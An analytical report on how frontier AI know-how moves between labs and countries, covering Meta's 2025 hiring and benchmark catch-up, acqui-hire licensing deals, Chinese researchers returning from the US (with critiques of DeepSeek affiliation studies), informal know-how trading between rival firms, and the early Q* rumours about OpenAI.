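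Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence with the declared plan of selling nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. Its chief executive, Daniel Gross, left for Meta in 2025. The company has no public model, so outsiders can't tell whether it is ahead of its rivals or far behind. Its valuation reflects investors' trust in Sutskever more than any result.

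### Meta's hiring campaign

All these founders had to raise money, rent chips and build a training system before their experience was of much use. Meta already had the chips and systems when it began hiring from its rivals in 2025, so its hiring came close to an experiment on what people add when compute is plentiful.

Meta needed help with its models. Llama 4 Maverick, released in April 2025, scored 18 on the Artificial Analysis index. That June, Meta paid more than $14 billion for a stake in Scale AI and the services of its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, according to Wheatley (2026) in *Meta says it has caught up with Anthropic and OpenAI*. Wang had never led the development of a frontier model, but Scale prepared training data for several of the leading labs, so he had a good idea of what data they were buying.

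Meta then hired four OpenAI researchers, Jiahui Yu, Shuchao Bi, Shengjia Zhao and Hongyu Ren (Gurman and Wagner, 2025, *Meta taps four OpenAI researchers for Superintelligence team*). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told his staff that the four had worked on models such as GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o3, and he soon made Zhao chief scientist of the new lab. Meta lacked reasoning models like OpenAI's, as the Llama 4 models it had released did not reason at length before answering.

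The size of Meta's offers is less certain. The Decoder reported offers of up to $300 million over four years. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke of signing bonuses of $100 million, but Beyer replied that he and his two colleagues had received no such bonuses. Even if 50 people had each received $300 million over four years, which nobody has reported, Meta would have paid them $3.75 billion a year, a small share of its planned spending for 2025. Gizmodo put that spending at $66 billion to $72 billion, mostly for data centres.

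The new lab released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026, nine months after Zuckerberg announced the lab. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026) scored it at 52, behind only models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and judged, generously, that Meta had essentially closed the gap in one release. By July the updated model was level with GPT-5.4, which was already on sale when the first Muse Spark came out, so Meta was at least three months behind. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.2* (2026) ranked Meta joint third among American labs in August. In September, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026), the version on general sale tied with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which was at least eight weeks old.

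| Meta's release in 2026 | Meta's score | Best rival's score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark, April | 52 | 57 | 5 |
| Muse Spark 1.1, July | 51 | 60 | 9 |
| Muse Spark 1.2, August | 54 | 61 | 7 |
| Muse Spark 1.3, September | 61 | 66 | 5 |

Artificial Analysis sometimes revises its index, so scores in the same row are safer to compare than scores in the same column. Wang told Bloomberg in September that Meta had caught up. A limited preview of Muse Spark 1.3 reached 62 but was still behind two Claude models. A successor followed in October, and Meta's own *Muse Wonder* (2026) describes it as state of the art at personal and professional tasks.

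Llama 4 shows that plentiful compute was not enough for Meta. The new staff are the most obvious of several possible explanations for the company's improvement between April 2025 and April 2026. The model that scored 18 did not reason before answering, and DeepSeek had published a working recipe for reasoning models in January 2025, so some of the improvement was open to any lab. Zuckerberg also reorganised the whole division and kept increasing the budget. In December 2025, Bloomberg reported that the team was distilling open models from Google, OpenAI and Alibaba for its next release.

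The individual test results also suggest that money mattered. Fortune (2026) reported that Muse Spark trailed its rivals on graduate-level science questions, scoring 89.5% against 94.3% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, but led all of them on HealthBench Hard, a difficult test of medical answers. Meta had enlisted more than 1,000 physicians to help prepare its health data, according to *Life After Llama*, and did not need former OpenAI staff to come up with that idea. Muse Spark was weaker at coding and at long tasks with tools, where one would have hoped to see the benefit of hiring from the leading labs.

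Meta's hires may well have saved it a year or more, but other labs reached the same level for less money. On the index of September 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored 60 to Meta's 61, and a month earlier Moonshot's Kimi K3 was three points ahead of Meta. Neither Z.ai nor Moonshot could match Meta's pay or its data centres.

Several of the recruits did not stay. In August 2025, Meta confirmed that one active member of the core team, Ethan Knight, had left after less than a month, according to an article from The Verge reposted by TechYes. Two others whom the press had reported as leaving never started work there. Business Insider counted at least eight departures, but these were from the wider superintelligence division, and some of those people had been at Meta for years. Early reports of an exodus were therefore exaggerated. Tulloch's departure matters more, because he had stayed for about eleven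 months, long enough to help with several releases and learn how Meta made them. Albergotti (2026), in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta*, cites a person briefed on the matter, who said that Tulloch had delayed leaving until Meta had launched its new models and assistant in September.

### Moves between the leaders in 2026

In the most prominent moves of 2026, researchers left one leading lab for another. On 17 June Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the transformer paper and co-leader of Google's Gemini models, announced that he was joining OpenAI. Sam Altman replied that he had wanted to work with Shazeer since OpenAI began (Moyo, 2026, *OpenAI hires Google AI chief Noam Shazeer*). On 19 June John Jumper, whose work on AlphaFold had won him a share of the chemistry Nobel in 2024, wrote that he was moving from Google DeepMind to Anthropic after almost nine years (Singh, 2026, *US scientist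 John Jumper to leave Google DeepMind for Anthropic*).

Shazeer's move looks more likely to transfer algorithmic secrets. He helped direct Gemini until that month and leads research on network design at OpenAI, according to a post by OpenAI's research chief that is translated in Huxiu's *AI传奇诺姆·沙泽尔离开谷歌加入OpenAI，曾为Transformer作者和Gemini负责人* (2026). He can remember which designs Google tried and dropped without taking any files.

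It is less clear what Anthropic gains from hiring Jumper. *诺奖得主、AlphaFold之父投奔Anthropic！谷歌48小时连跑俩大将* (听雨, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that he had recently been a core member of Google's AI coding team, a field where Google's own staff worried they were behind Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic did not disclose his new role. His judgement and his standing among scientists are more plausible reasons for the hire than his knowledge of a weaker competitor's methods.

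Moves like these tend to make the leading labs more alike, and a follower benefits only when someone later brings it the shared knowledge. No one can yet attribute a model's improvement to Shazeer or Jumper, since both joined large teams with work already under way.

The number of such moves is uncertain. Keenable's automated tally, *Half of all frontier-lab moves ended at Meta*, lists 51 between January 2025 and August 2026. It draws partly on second-hand reports, so its entries are leads to check, and it covers only named researchers whose moves became public. Labs surely also gain a good deal of know-how from engineers whose names never appear in the news.

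### Hiring a team without buying the company

Shazeer's career also shows how a large company can hire most of a start-up's talent at once. He left Google in 2021 and co-founded Character.AI, which makes chatbots with invented personalities. In 2024 Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion to rehire Shazeer, hire key members of his team and get Character.AI's technology (Haranas, 2026, *OpenAI Hires Google Gemini AI Guru*).

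In a deal of this kind, the larger company pays the start-up for a licence to its technology, then hires the founders and the staff it wants. The start-up uses the fee to pay its investors and carries on with its remaining staff. Microsoft did much the same with Inflection AI in March 2024, for a reported $650 million, and Google with the coding company Windsurf in July 2025, for a reported $2.4 billion.

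These deals can transfer more know-how than ordinary hiring because a whole team arrives at once, and the licence may also let the team bring code and models that would get an individual employee sued. The buyer in effect gets documents and tacit knowledge in one lawful purchase.

The results have been mixed. Under Shazeer and his co-leaders, Gemini caught up with ChatGPT on several tests, according to Huxiu, but Google also had thousands of other people working on Gemini and its own chips to run it on. Shazeer had moved to OpenAI less than two years after the deal. Microsoft released MAI-1-preview, its first large language model trained entirely in-house, 17 months after the Inflection deal, and the model entered a popular public ranking in 13th place. Microsoft had ample compute, but its contract with OpenAI limited how large a model it could train during that time, which weakens the apparent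 evidence against the value of a hired team.

### Separating know-how from capital

A founder's experience can give a lab better methods, which get more out of each chip, and a better reputation, which attracts money for more chips. These effects multiply, so if a founder's know-how makes training twice as efficient and the founder's name brings in ten times as much money for compute, the lab has 20 times the effective compute of an unknown competitor. Crediting the whole difference to know-how overestimates its effect tenfold.

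The obvious remedy is to compare labs with equal budgets, but this can understate the value of founders' experience. Investors pay partly for real skill, and the comparison leaves out any extra money that skill helped raise. It measures only how much know-how adds once a lab has chips. That is more useful for judging what a follower gains by hiring from a leader, because most followers that hire already have some chips.

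The other difficulty is that less successful ventures are forgotten, so anyone who judges the value of founders' know-how from Anthropic alone will greatly overestimate it. Inflection, whose founders included DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman, raised about $1.5 billion. It announced a model close to GPT-4 less than two weeks before Microsoft hired most of its staff. Ashish Vaswani and Niki Parmar, two of the eight researchers who wrote the transformer paper, helped to start Adept, which raised more than $400 million, and then founded Essential AI. Neither Adept nor Essential AI built a frontier model. Amazon took on much of Adept's team in 2024, and Nvidia took on Essential AI's in 2026.

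Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, ask why some AI projects succeeded while others stalled, failed or were absorbed. A fair comparison would need to count all four outcomes and choose the companies before knowing how each one fared. One could take every company that announced at least $100 million for training its own general-purpose language models between, say, 2021 and 2025, and divide them by whether any founder had recently helped to train a large model at a leading lab. Within each group, one would match companies by starting year and compute used, then count the months until each came within a set distance of the frontier. Safe Superintelligence would count as not having come that close yet, and Adept as never having done so.

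The group without insiders would include AI21 Labs, which released its large model before Anthropic had described one, and DeepSeek, whose founder ran a hedge fund and had never worked at a frontier lab. These two examples show that a company can build a large model without founders from a leading lab. But the comparison might cover only a few dozen companies, and far fewer after matching. It may be impossible for the most expensive labs, because investors seldom give a billion dollars to people who have never trained a large model.

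## Researchers who return from the United States to China

Some Chinese researchers take what they learned in the United States back to China. One of them founded Moonshot, and others now hold senior research posts at ByteDance and Tencent, two of China's largest internet companies. How much they can bring from the leading labs depends mostly on where and when they worked in the United States.

### Students, academics and lab staff

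Many returnees studied in the United States but never worked there. A master's student learns the field from courses and papers, and anyone in Beijing can read nearly all the same material. The degree also provides good training, better English and contacts.

Researchers returning from American universities bring back more tacit knowledge than secrets. A doctoral student who works beside an experienced supervisor for five years learns which problems are worth attempting and how to tell a real result from a lucky one. Academics have few secrets to take home because university careers depend on publishing and hardly any universities can afford to train a frontier-size model.

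Only people who have worked inside a frontier lab can carry its recent algorithmic secrets, and what they know depends on when they worked there. An intern at Google in 2018 worked on research that Google mostly published, while someone who left OpenAI in 2025 had seen methods that OpenAI keeps secret. Most statistics on returnees count degrees, papers and university posts, so they mainly describe former students and academics.

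### Where DeepSeek's researchers came from

DeepSeek names its researchers on its papers, which makes it easier to study than most labs. For *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) looked up the 223 researchers named on DeepSeek's first five papers in OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research publications. OpenAlex profiles list the institutions named on each author's papers. They put these institutions in date order to trace paths such as from China to the United States and back. They found profiles for 211 of the researchers and affiliations for 201.

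Of those 201 researchers, 111 had only ever had Chinese affiliations. Forty-nine had held an American affiliation at some point, 31 of them for a single year. Nine had spent five years or more at American institutions, and three of them were still at one.

An update from the Hoover Institution (2026) added the papers on DeepSeek V3.2 and V4. The seven papers have 356 authors, 271 of whom have known affiliations. Of these, 145 (53.5%) had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions, and 80 had been at an American one. Among the authors who had moved between countries, 70.3% had ended up in China. How long someone had spent in the United States did not predict whether they returned to China.

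More than half of the known researchers at one of China's best labs had apparently never worked or studied abroad. They must have learned about American methods from papers, released models and colleagues, or worked things out for themselves.

The figures for the rest are less reliable, because OpenAlex can confuse people who share a name, especially when Chinese names are written in Latin letters. The American affiliations that Zegart and Johnston list include Boston Children's Hospital, Pfizer and a maker of fuel cells. They describe one author, Minghua Zhang, as having spent over a decade at Stony Brook University and the State University of New York, but a well-known atmospheric scientist at Stony Brook has the same name. They also list DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, among those who moved repeatedly between China and the United States, although according to public accounts he has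 always studied and worked in China.

The figures for the core group of 31 people who signed every paper also suggest a problem with the data. The group still numbered 31 after two more papers, so it should consist of the same people. In 2025, 14 of the 28 with known affiliations were listed as having only been at Chinese institutions. By 2026 the number was ten. They are unlikely to have acquired foreign careers while building DeepSeek's models, so the catalogue's records probably changed.

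Mistakes of this kind mostly show time abroad for researchers who never left China, so the true share of home-grown researchers may be higher than 53.5%. They also inflate citation counts. The Hoover Institution calls the 80 authors with American affiliations the most accomplished in the pool, with an average of 4,108 citations, but a few senior professors from other fields could raise that average a good deal.

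Affiliation data also miss jobs that produce no papers. In January 2025 Zhiding Yu, a researcher at Nvidia, wrote on X that his former intern Zizheng Pan had chosen DeepSeek over a full-time job at Nvidia. Nvidia is not on Zegart and Johnston's list, and neither are OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Google appears once, as a current affiliation, so even if the match is right, it doesn't show that anyone brought Google's methods to DeepSeek. The leading labs now publish so little that an engineer could work at one for three years without appearing in OpenAlex. The list contains no evidence of former staff of the leading labs at DeepSeek, but it can't rule them out.

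Zegart and Johnston describe the returns as a "one-way knowledge transfer" to China. Their data show where people were, but not what they learned there or used afterwards, so a year at the University of North Texas would count the same as a year on OpenAI's reasoning team.

Job advertisements also suggest that Chinese labs rely mainly on young people trained in China. *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026) found that six Chinese companies asked technical applicants for an average of 1.6 years of experience, against 5.5 years at American labs. The Chinese average counts campus recruitment as requiring no experience, but it was still only 3.4 years among advertisements that gave a figure. Companies rarely advertise for senior people such as the head of a rival's research team, so these figures are weak evidence about the few they approach directly.

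### Why most researchers stay and most of DeepSeek's went back

Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, sampled 675 researchers who had papers at the 2019 meeting of NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences. Of these, 100 had taken their first degree in China and were at American institutions that year. By 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese ones and three had moved elsewhere.

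The Hoover Institution found that 70.3% of DeepSeek's internationally mobile authors ended up in China, while Sheehan and Zhuang found that only 10% of their group did. Both figures can be right because the studies sampled different groups. Suppose 1,000 Chinese researchers work in the United States and 100 return to China, 40 of them to the same lab. Nearly everyone at that lab with American experience will be a returnee, and a study of its staff would miss the 900 researchers who stayed in the United States. Because DeepSeek is a Chinese company, its 70% share is, if anything, surprisingly low, and wrong matches in OpenAlex may be part of the reason.

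| Source | Who was counted | Result | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoover Institution | Authors of DeepSeek's papers who had moved between countries | 70.3% ended up in China | Where one lab's mobile researchers are now |
| Sheehan and Zhuang | 100 Chinese-origin researchers at US institutions in 2019 | 10% had gone to China by 2025 | How many established researchers leave |

The researchers Sheehan and Zhuang studied probably overlap very little with the DeepSeek authors who had American affiliations. Those researchers had a paper accepted at a highly selective conference while working in America, and many went on to long careers there. Of those who stayed, 41 now work for American companies and 40 are professors. Most of the DeepSeek authors with an American affiliation had it for one year.

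With a sample of only 100, the true share who went to China could be anywhere from about 5% to 17%, even if the sample was random. A few departures can matter a lot. Of the ten who went to China, two founded companies, two took leading roles at large technology firms and five became professors at top universities.

Younger researchers may also behave differently from people who were already settled in 2019. Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, published in September 2026, repeats the conference count with more than 10,000 authors from NeurIPS 2025. The share of researchers working in the United States fell from 46% in 2022 to 34% in 2025, while the share working in China rose from 27% to 41%. Among those with a first degree from China, the share working in China rose from 57% to 69%. *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026)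 says the career histories came from the researchers' own profiles on the paper submission website, which should cause fewer mix-ups than matching names.

The 69% includes everyone who never left China, so it is not evidence of a wave of returns. The Carnegie Endowment's explanation for the figures is that more graduates are staying in China from the start. The United States still had 2,145 more of these researchers than had taken their first degree there, while China had 1,729 fewer. Researchers who never leave China have no inside knowledge of American labs to bring back, so the number of researchers in China can grow quickly while returnees bring back few secrets.

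### Why people go back

Pay seldom gives the most sought-after researchers a good reason to return to China. ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026), citing a Chinese outlet, puts the highest annual packages in China at 20 million yuan, or $2.78 million. Meta's largest reported offers are $75 million a year, about 27 times as much. Few people get either, and the gap for an ordinary engineer is surely much smaller. Stan notes that Chinese AI firms have also begun giving engineers shares to keep them.

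Founders have more to gain. 凤凰网's *彭博社：中国人才不再迷恋美国，AI天才们正成群结队回家* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg article, reports that Moonshot raised money in the summer of 2026 at a valuation of $35 billion. Local governments also compete for returning entrepreneurs. Shenzhen gives eligible entrepreneurs up to 1 million yuan, and a district of Beijing offers housing and office space. A million yuan would pay for little model training, but this help may matter to someone starting a small company. One founder with degrees from Berkeley and Harvard said that investors, officials, staff and customers in China all valued his background more than people in Silicon Valley would have.

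Visa problems push people in the same direction. Sheehan and Zhuang write that from 2018 many Chinese students faced long delays in renewing their visas and did not know whether they could finish their degrees. Some described customs officers searching their phones and laptops. In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, 42% said they felt racially profiled by the US government. More recently, the Trump administration has proposed a fee of $103,265 for new H-1B visas, the usual permit for skilled foreign workers. An employer might well pay that for a famous researcher but hesitate over a new graduate, in which case the fee would mostly turn away people who have not yet learned any lab's secrets.

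The career reasons have probably changed most. Ten years ago a Chinese researcher who wanted to work on the best models had little choice but to leave. But Nikkei Asia's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* quotes a Princeton student who was considering a job at ByteDance: "I can work on the frontier of AI development back in China, too." A doctoral student in Texas guessed that 30% of the AI researchers around them were going back. That guess is based on one student's circle, but it is three times the share that Sheehan and Zhuang found among older researchers.

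Some researchers return for reasons unrelated to either country's policies. One who had lived apart from his wife while studying at MIT went back to China and joined Zhipu AI, and he explained on a podcast that he had done so for her.

### Yang Zhilin and Moonshot

Yang Zhilin was one of Sheehan and Zhuang's ten. He earned his first degree at Tsinghua University and then a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University, with stints at Facebook AI Research and Google Brain. He was a lead author of Transformer-XL and XLNet, two language-model papers from 2019. Transformer-XL let a model carry information from one stretch of text to the next, so it could use much longer passages. Apple wanted to hire him. According to 凤凰网, an Apple executive who heard that he was going back to China suggested that he work in the company's Beijing office.

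Sheehan and Zhuang date his return to 2023, when he founded Moonshot, but he had worked on Chinese models before then. Recurrent AI, an earlier start-up he co-founded, helped Huawei build its Pangu language model in 2021.

Moonshot's models have improved since its first chatbot, released in October 2023, which was best known for accepting about 200,000 Chinese characters at once. Three years later, Kimi K3.1 Pro was no more than two months behind the best public closed models. Yang's American training probably helped. Moonshot's early interest in long texts looks like a continuation of his work on Transformer-XL, and a founder with well-known papers finds it easier to attract staff and investors.

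But Google and Carnegie Mellon had published the work, and Yang finished his doctorate before OpenAI described GPT-3. Any unpublished details he remembered from Google Brain were about four years old when Moonshot began and seven by the time of Kimi K3. He could not have learned there how to train a modern reasoning model. Moonshot shows what a very good researcher with an American education can do in China. It is poor evidence that returnees spread the current secrets of American labs, though people often cite Yang to argue this.

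### Wu Yonghui and ByteDance

Wu Yonghui had far more recent knowledge. He spent 17 years at Google, where he was the first author of the 2016 paper on its neural translation system and later became a vice-president. The Information described him as one of the key researchers in charge of Gemini. In early 2025 he joined ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, to help lead its AI research, and reported directly to the chief executive, according to two employees.

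Like Noam Shazeer, he could remember which designs Google had tried for Gemini and dropped. He would probably also know how the company divided its compute between projects.

ByteDance's models were already improving before Wu arrived and continued to improve afterwards. The company released Doubao 1.5 Pro, a strong general model, in January 2025. In March its researchers, with colleagues at Tsinghua, published DAPO, the reinforcement learning method that Khatri and colleagues later used for comparison. In April, when Wu had been there for about two months, ByteDance reported that a new reasoning model had scored 86.7% on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, ahead of DeepSeek-R1. Most of that work must have been under way when he came, and DeepSeek's recipe for reasoning models was already public.

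Doubao 1.6 followed in June 2025 and Doubao 2.0 in February 2026, by which time Wu had been in charge long enough to have shaped the whole project. Outsiders cannot tell whether his memory of Gemini explains the models' improvement. ByteDance is very rich by Chinese standards and had hired heavily, and Wu was an experienced manager, so the models might also have improved under a good manager who knew no rival's secrets.

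Know-how that reaches one Chinese company can spread to others. ChinaTechNews reports that nearly 70 technical specialists left ByteDance's model team in the year to late 2026 and about 30 joined Tencent. If Wu did bring useful lessons from Google, some of the people who heard them now work for a competitor.

### Yao Shunyu and Tencent

Tencent announced on 17 December 2025 that Yao Shunyu, a 28-year-old researcher who had worked at OpenAI, would be its chief AI scientist. It also put him in charge of its language models and the systems for training and running them. Another researcher called Yao Shunyu moved from Anthropic to Google DeepMind that year, so matching researchers by name can confuse the two.

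His best-known work is public. Caixin's *In Depth* (2026) credits him with the ideas behind ReAct and Tree of Thoughts, and with a part in the SWE-bench test. ReAct has a model alternate between reasoning and actions such as a web search, so that each result can change the next step. Tree of Thoughts has a model explore several lines of reasoning and abandon the bad ones. SWE-bench measures whether models can fix real software bugs. All three date from before he joined OpenAI in 2024.

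At OpenAI, Yao helped to launch Operator, which controls a web browser, and Deep Research, which writes reports using material from many websites. OpenAI has described what these products do but has kept most training details private. Yao could remember which kinds of practice task taught a model to use a browser, or how often the rewards went wrong. Of the three, he is the clearest example of someone who could bring a Chinese company recent knowledge of how a leading lab trains agents.

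Zheng (2026), in *China's Tencent Hires Second Former OpenAI Researcher to LLM Department, Source Says*, reports that Tencent released a preview of its Hy3 model in April 2026 and the full version in early July. Dowson Tong, a Tencent executive, had said in June that the company's models had made great progress, but executives usually praise their own products. Moonshot had the best open-weight model in December, so Tencent has not overtaken its Chinese rivals in open weights.

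If a new training run takes about three months, Yao could have affected the later stages of the preview and most of what changed between April and July. Tong said that Yao had done a lot to simplify things at Tencent, which sounds more like better organisation than a secret method. The 30 or so engineers from ByteDance brought experience of computing systems, data and image models, so Tencent would probably have improved even without anyone from OpenAI.

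Tencent evidently thought hiring Yao was worthwhile. According to a source at the company, it has since hired Tian Yonglong, who worked at Google DeepMind and then with Yao at OpenAI, to develop models that handle both images and text. These two hires are still very few compared with the teams Meta hired.

### How many lab staff go back

Three famous cases are too few to show how many researchers return. The *Financial Times* has reported a headhunter's figure of more than 30 relocations to China in a year. There are few other numbers for recent moves, but this one is weak evidence. A headhunter earns money when people change jobs, and so has an interest in describing a busy market. One recruiter also sees only part of that market, so the true total could be much higher. Without names or job histories, nobody else can check how many of the 30 had worked on a leading lab's models and how many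 came from universities or other kinds of company.

The 30 relocations also need to be compared with the number of researchers who could have left. If American labs employed 1,500 Chinese-origin researchers (an invented figure) and all 30 came from that group, 2% would be leaving each year. Sheehan and Zhuang's ten departures out of 100 over six years come to about 1.7% a year, so 30 relocations could be ordinary even if each one made the news. Someone would have to count in the same way for several years to detect a real increase.

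A few returning researchers might still be enough to spread a method. One person can explain a training trick to a whole company, and further arrivals then add little. The count of returnees would be more useful if it recorded what each person had worked on and how recently.

### What the United States gains and loses

Matt Sheehan, of the Carnegie Endowment, told Nikkei Asia that nobody can know what share of Chinese researchers are spies, but that Chinese researchers do a quarter to a third of American AI research. He finds it very hard to imagine that theft or other losses could match that contribution.

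A study by the Paulson Institute, an American think tank, found that 38% of the top AI researchers at US organisations in 2022 had graduated from Chinese universities. 凤凰网's *华盛顿邮报：全球AI精英六成来自中国，最强论文也都出自中国* (2026), which summarises a *Washington Post* article, reports that half of the first members of Meta's superintelligence lab came from China, according to a leaked list. *The Economist* found a lower share among the contributors to GPT-5, 15% of whom had at least one Chinese degree.

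Know-how has also travelled from China to the United States. Kaiming He and his colleagues developed ResNet, a way of training very deep networks, at Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing. Its central idea is now part of almost every large model, including ChatGPT and Gemini. Kaiming He is now a professor at MIT and also works for Google DeepMind.

A rough calculation shows why Sheehan's argument is persuasive. If Chinese researchers did a quarter of a lab's research, and progress fell in proportion when they left, the lab would make nine months of progress in a year instead of twelve. If the share were 15%, as for GPT-5, it would lose a little under two months. Returnees would have to speed up China's labs by as much every year to do equal damage. The calculation overstates the loss, because a lab short of chips would lose less than a quarter of its progress, and it could hire replacements.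 But it also leaves out the work those researchers would then do for Chinese labs, which would strengthen Sheehan's argument.

The best reply is that comparing the two totals is a mistake, because the United States has options between keeping every Chinese researcher and keeping none. A lab could retain almost all of the contribution while giving fewer people access to its most valuable methods. The decision then depends on how much each extra precaution protects and how much work it prevents, and a large total contribution is little evidence of either. Some of the benefit also leaves America, since followers soon learn from whatever a leader publishes or sells, including the parts that Chinese researchers built, while a secret that goes straight to a rival removes some of the leader's advantage.

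Returnees may also have a bigger effect than their own work suggests, because they teach others. *China's Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home* (Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions, 2026) summarises a study of more than 600,000 papers in chemistry, physics and the life sciences. When scientists in China first wrote a paper with a returnee, a citation-based measure of their quality rose by about 8% that year and by about 15% after three years. These scientists already had co-authors abroad, so foreign contacts alone are unlikely to explain the gain. One more returnee at a typical institution was associated with a 17% gain even among local scientists who never worked with one. That figure seems too large to be entirely due to the returnee. Institutions that are already improving probably attract people from abroad more easily.

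The returnees in the study were scientists who published in leading journals, and the study does not cover AI. They passed on expertise, contacts and knowledge of how good journals work, none of which is secret. If returning AI researchers help their colleagues in the same way, tighter security at American labs would do almost nothing to prevent it. The United States could keep that benefit only by persuading more of them to stay, and Sheehan wants the government to make it easier for Chinese nationals with doctorates to work in the country.

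His argument is weaker when applied to the few people who know a lab's newest methods. It does not justify letting all of them see everything, and a lab can limit access under the same rules for staff of every nationality. People can also steal files without moving back to China for good. Prosecutors accused Linwei Ding of taking Google's AI files while he still worked for the company in California.

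## Leaks without a change of employer

Know-how also spreads when nobody changes jobs or sets out to steal anything. Researchers talk to friends, insiders talk to reporters, companies publish files by mistake, and contractors work for several labs at once.

### Talk among friends

When Schneider and Hauser asked how unpublished methods spread, Shawn Wang answered "just San Francisco parties". People at different labs went to university together or used to share an office, and they still see one another. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has made a similar claim with more alarm. Buck, who gave the 2.5-month estimate above, often gets his best gossip about one company from friends at another. He and Anders think some labs are pretty good at tracking rumours about their competitors.

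Information passed on this way has to be short enough to say aloud and remember. The best-known example is the design of GPT-4. OpenAI did not publish it, but in 2023 the programmer George Hotz, who had never worked there, said on Wang's podcast that GPT-4 was a mixture of experts. In such a network each word passes through only a few of several large sub-networks, which saves compute. The rumour was that GPT-4 had eight sub-networks of 220 billion parameters each.

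A rival could use the rumour to estimate what GPT-4 cost to run and to decide whether to try the same design, but not to build GPT-4, because it left out the training data, the settings and the software. Google researchers had published the basic design years earlier, so the rumour added only that OpenAI thought it worth using at that size. Even that was uncertain, and Wang still said in 2024 that outsiders did not know how big GPT-4 was.

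Some of this talk ends up in print under another name. Wang accuses the South Korean company Upstage of taking an idea that was already circulating, giving it a new name and publishing a paper on it. If this happens often, a follower with no friends in San Francisco can pick up some of the gossip a few months later by reading papers.

### Why engineers help their rivals

Engineers in older industries have long given technical help to competitors, and their employers have not always minded. The economist Eric von Hippel interviewed managers at 11 American steel minimill firms, which melt scrap in electric furnaces. He reports the results in *Cooperation Between Rivals*, a chapter of *The Sources of Innovation* (1988). Ten of the firms routinely shared methods they regarded as their own, sometimes with direct competitors. Some trained a rival's workers free of charge or sent people to help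 set up its equipment.

He calls this informal know-how trading. An engineer with a problem rings someone at another firm who has probably solved it. The other engineer helps if the answer is useful but not vital, and if the caller seems likely to be able to return the favour. Neither keeps a record, but both remember that the caller owes a favour.

Von Hippel explains the habit with a small model in which two firms each know one thing that the other does not. A piece of know-how earns a firm *R* if its rival also has it, and *R* + Δ*R* if the rival does not. The table gives one firm's earnings.

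| | Rival shares | Rival keeps quiet |
|---|---|---|
| Firm shares | 2*R* | *R* |
| Firm keeps quiet | 2*R* + Δ*R* | *R* + Δ*R* |

In any single exchange, a firm gains Δ*R* by keeping quiet, whatever its rival does. But if two firms deal with each other repeatedly, each earns 2*R* per exchange if they always share and *R* + Δ*R* if they never do. Sharing is therefore better if *R* is larger than Δ*R*, that is, if the know-how is useful but gives little advantage over the competition.

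Aerospace engineers told von Hippel and his students that they swapped most know-how freely, stopped when a big government contract was coming up, and started again once someone had won it. The know-how hadn't changed, but rivals had no time to work it out themselves before the bid, so Δ*R*, the extra profit from having it exclusively, was temporarily high.

Schrader (1990), in *Informal Technology Transfer Between Firms*, tested the idea on 294 managers in the same steel industry. In the previous year, 83% of them had given technical information to a colleague at another steel firm. Schrader asked half the managers about the last time they had helped and the other half about the last time they had refused, which produced 119 cases of help and 85 refusals. Managers were more likely to refuse when the caller worked for a direct competitor, when the information mattered a lot to their own firm,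 and when the caller could not easily have found it elsewhere. Even so, about 29% of the help went to firms that were probably competitors. The managers were describing their own conduct and may have made it sound more loyal than it was.

### Whether AI labs trade in the same way

If the model holds, AI researchers should talk about some things and not others. In an invented example, two labs have each found a different fix for a fault in Nvidia's chips. Each fix saves a lab ten days, and gives it the equivalent of two more if the other lab doesn't have it. Each lab then gains 20 days if both share and 12 if neither does. If each lab instead has a new training method that saves 30 days, with a benefit equal to another 90 if the other lab doesn't have it, each gains 60 days if both share and 120 if neither does. The leading labs also release models so often that they resemble aerospace firms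 that always have a bid coming up.

The little evidence available is consistent with researchers not freely trading their employers' main methods. If they did, a good deal should have been common knowledge across the frontier labs without also being public, but Buck and Anders know of relatively little that was.

But minimill bosses knew about the trading and approved of it, while AI labs forbid much of it and compartmentalise their staff. These restrictions may not stop it altogether, since von Hippel found engineers in some other industries trading more or less covertly. A researcher's own interests also matter more when a rival might offer several million dollars a year. Researchers who help people at other labs become better known to future employers, although von Hippel points out that nobody wants to hire someone with a habit of betraying secrets.

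The need to offer something in return probably matters most for followers. The steel managers Schrader surveyed were more willing to help people at technically strong firms. A researcher at OpenAI may get a useful answer from a friend at Anthropic because each has something the other wants. A follower seven months behind has less to offer, especially if, like DeepSeek and Moonshot, it has already published many of its best methods. Trading should therefore help the leaders keep up with one another more than it helps followers catch up. This is a guess based on the steel industry, since nobody seems to have repeated Schrader's survey at AI labs.

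### From Q* to o1

OpenAI's first reasoning model is a good test of how useful leaks are, because rumours about it circulated for almost ten months before its release. In November 2023, just after OpenAI's board had dismissed and reinstated Sam Altman, Reuters' *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023) described a project called Q*, pronounced "Q-star". According to an anonymous source, the model could solve certain mathematical problems at the level of schoolchildren when given vast computing resources, which had made researchers very optimistic. Reuters also reported that OpenAI had merged its Code Gen and Math Gen teams to improve the reasoning of existing models.

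Press reports disagreed on the rest. Reuters' sources said staff had warned the board about the discovery in a letter, but The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers reportedly warned internally about breakthrough AI discovery "Q-Star"* cites a source who told The Verge that the board never received one. No account explained how Q* worked.

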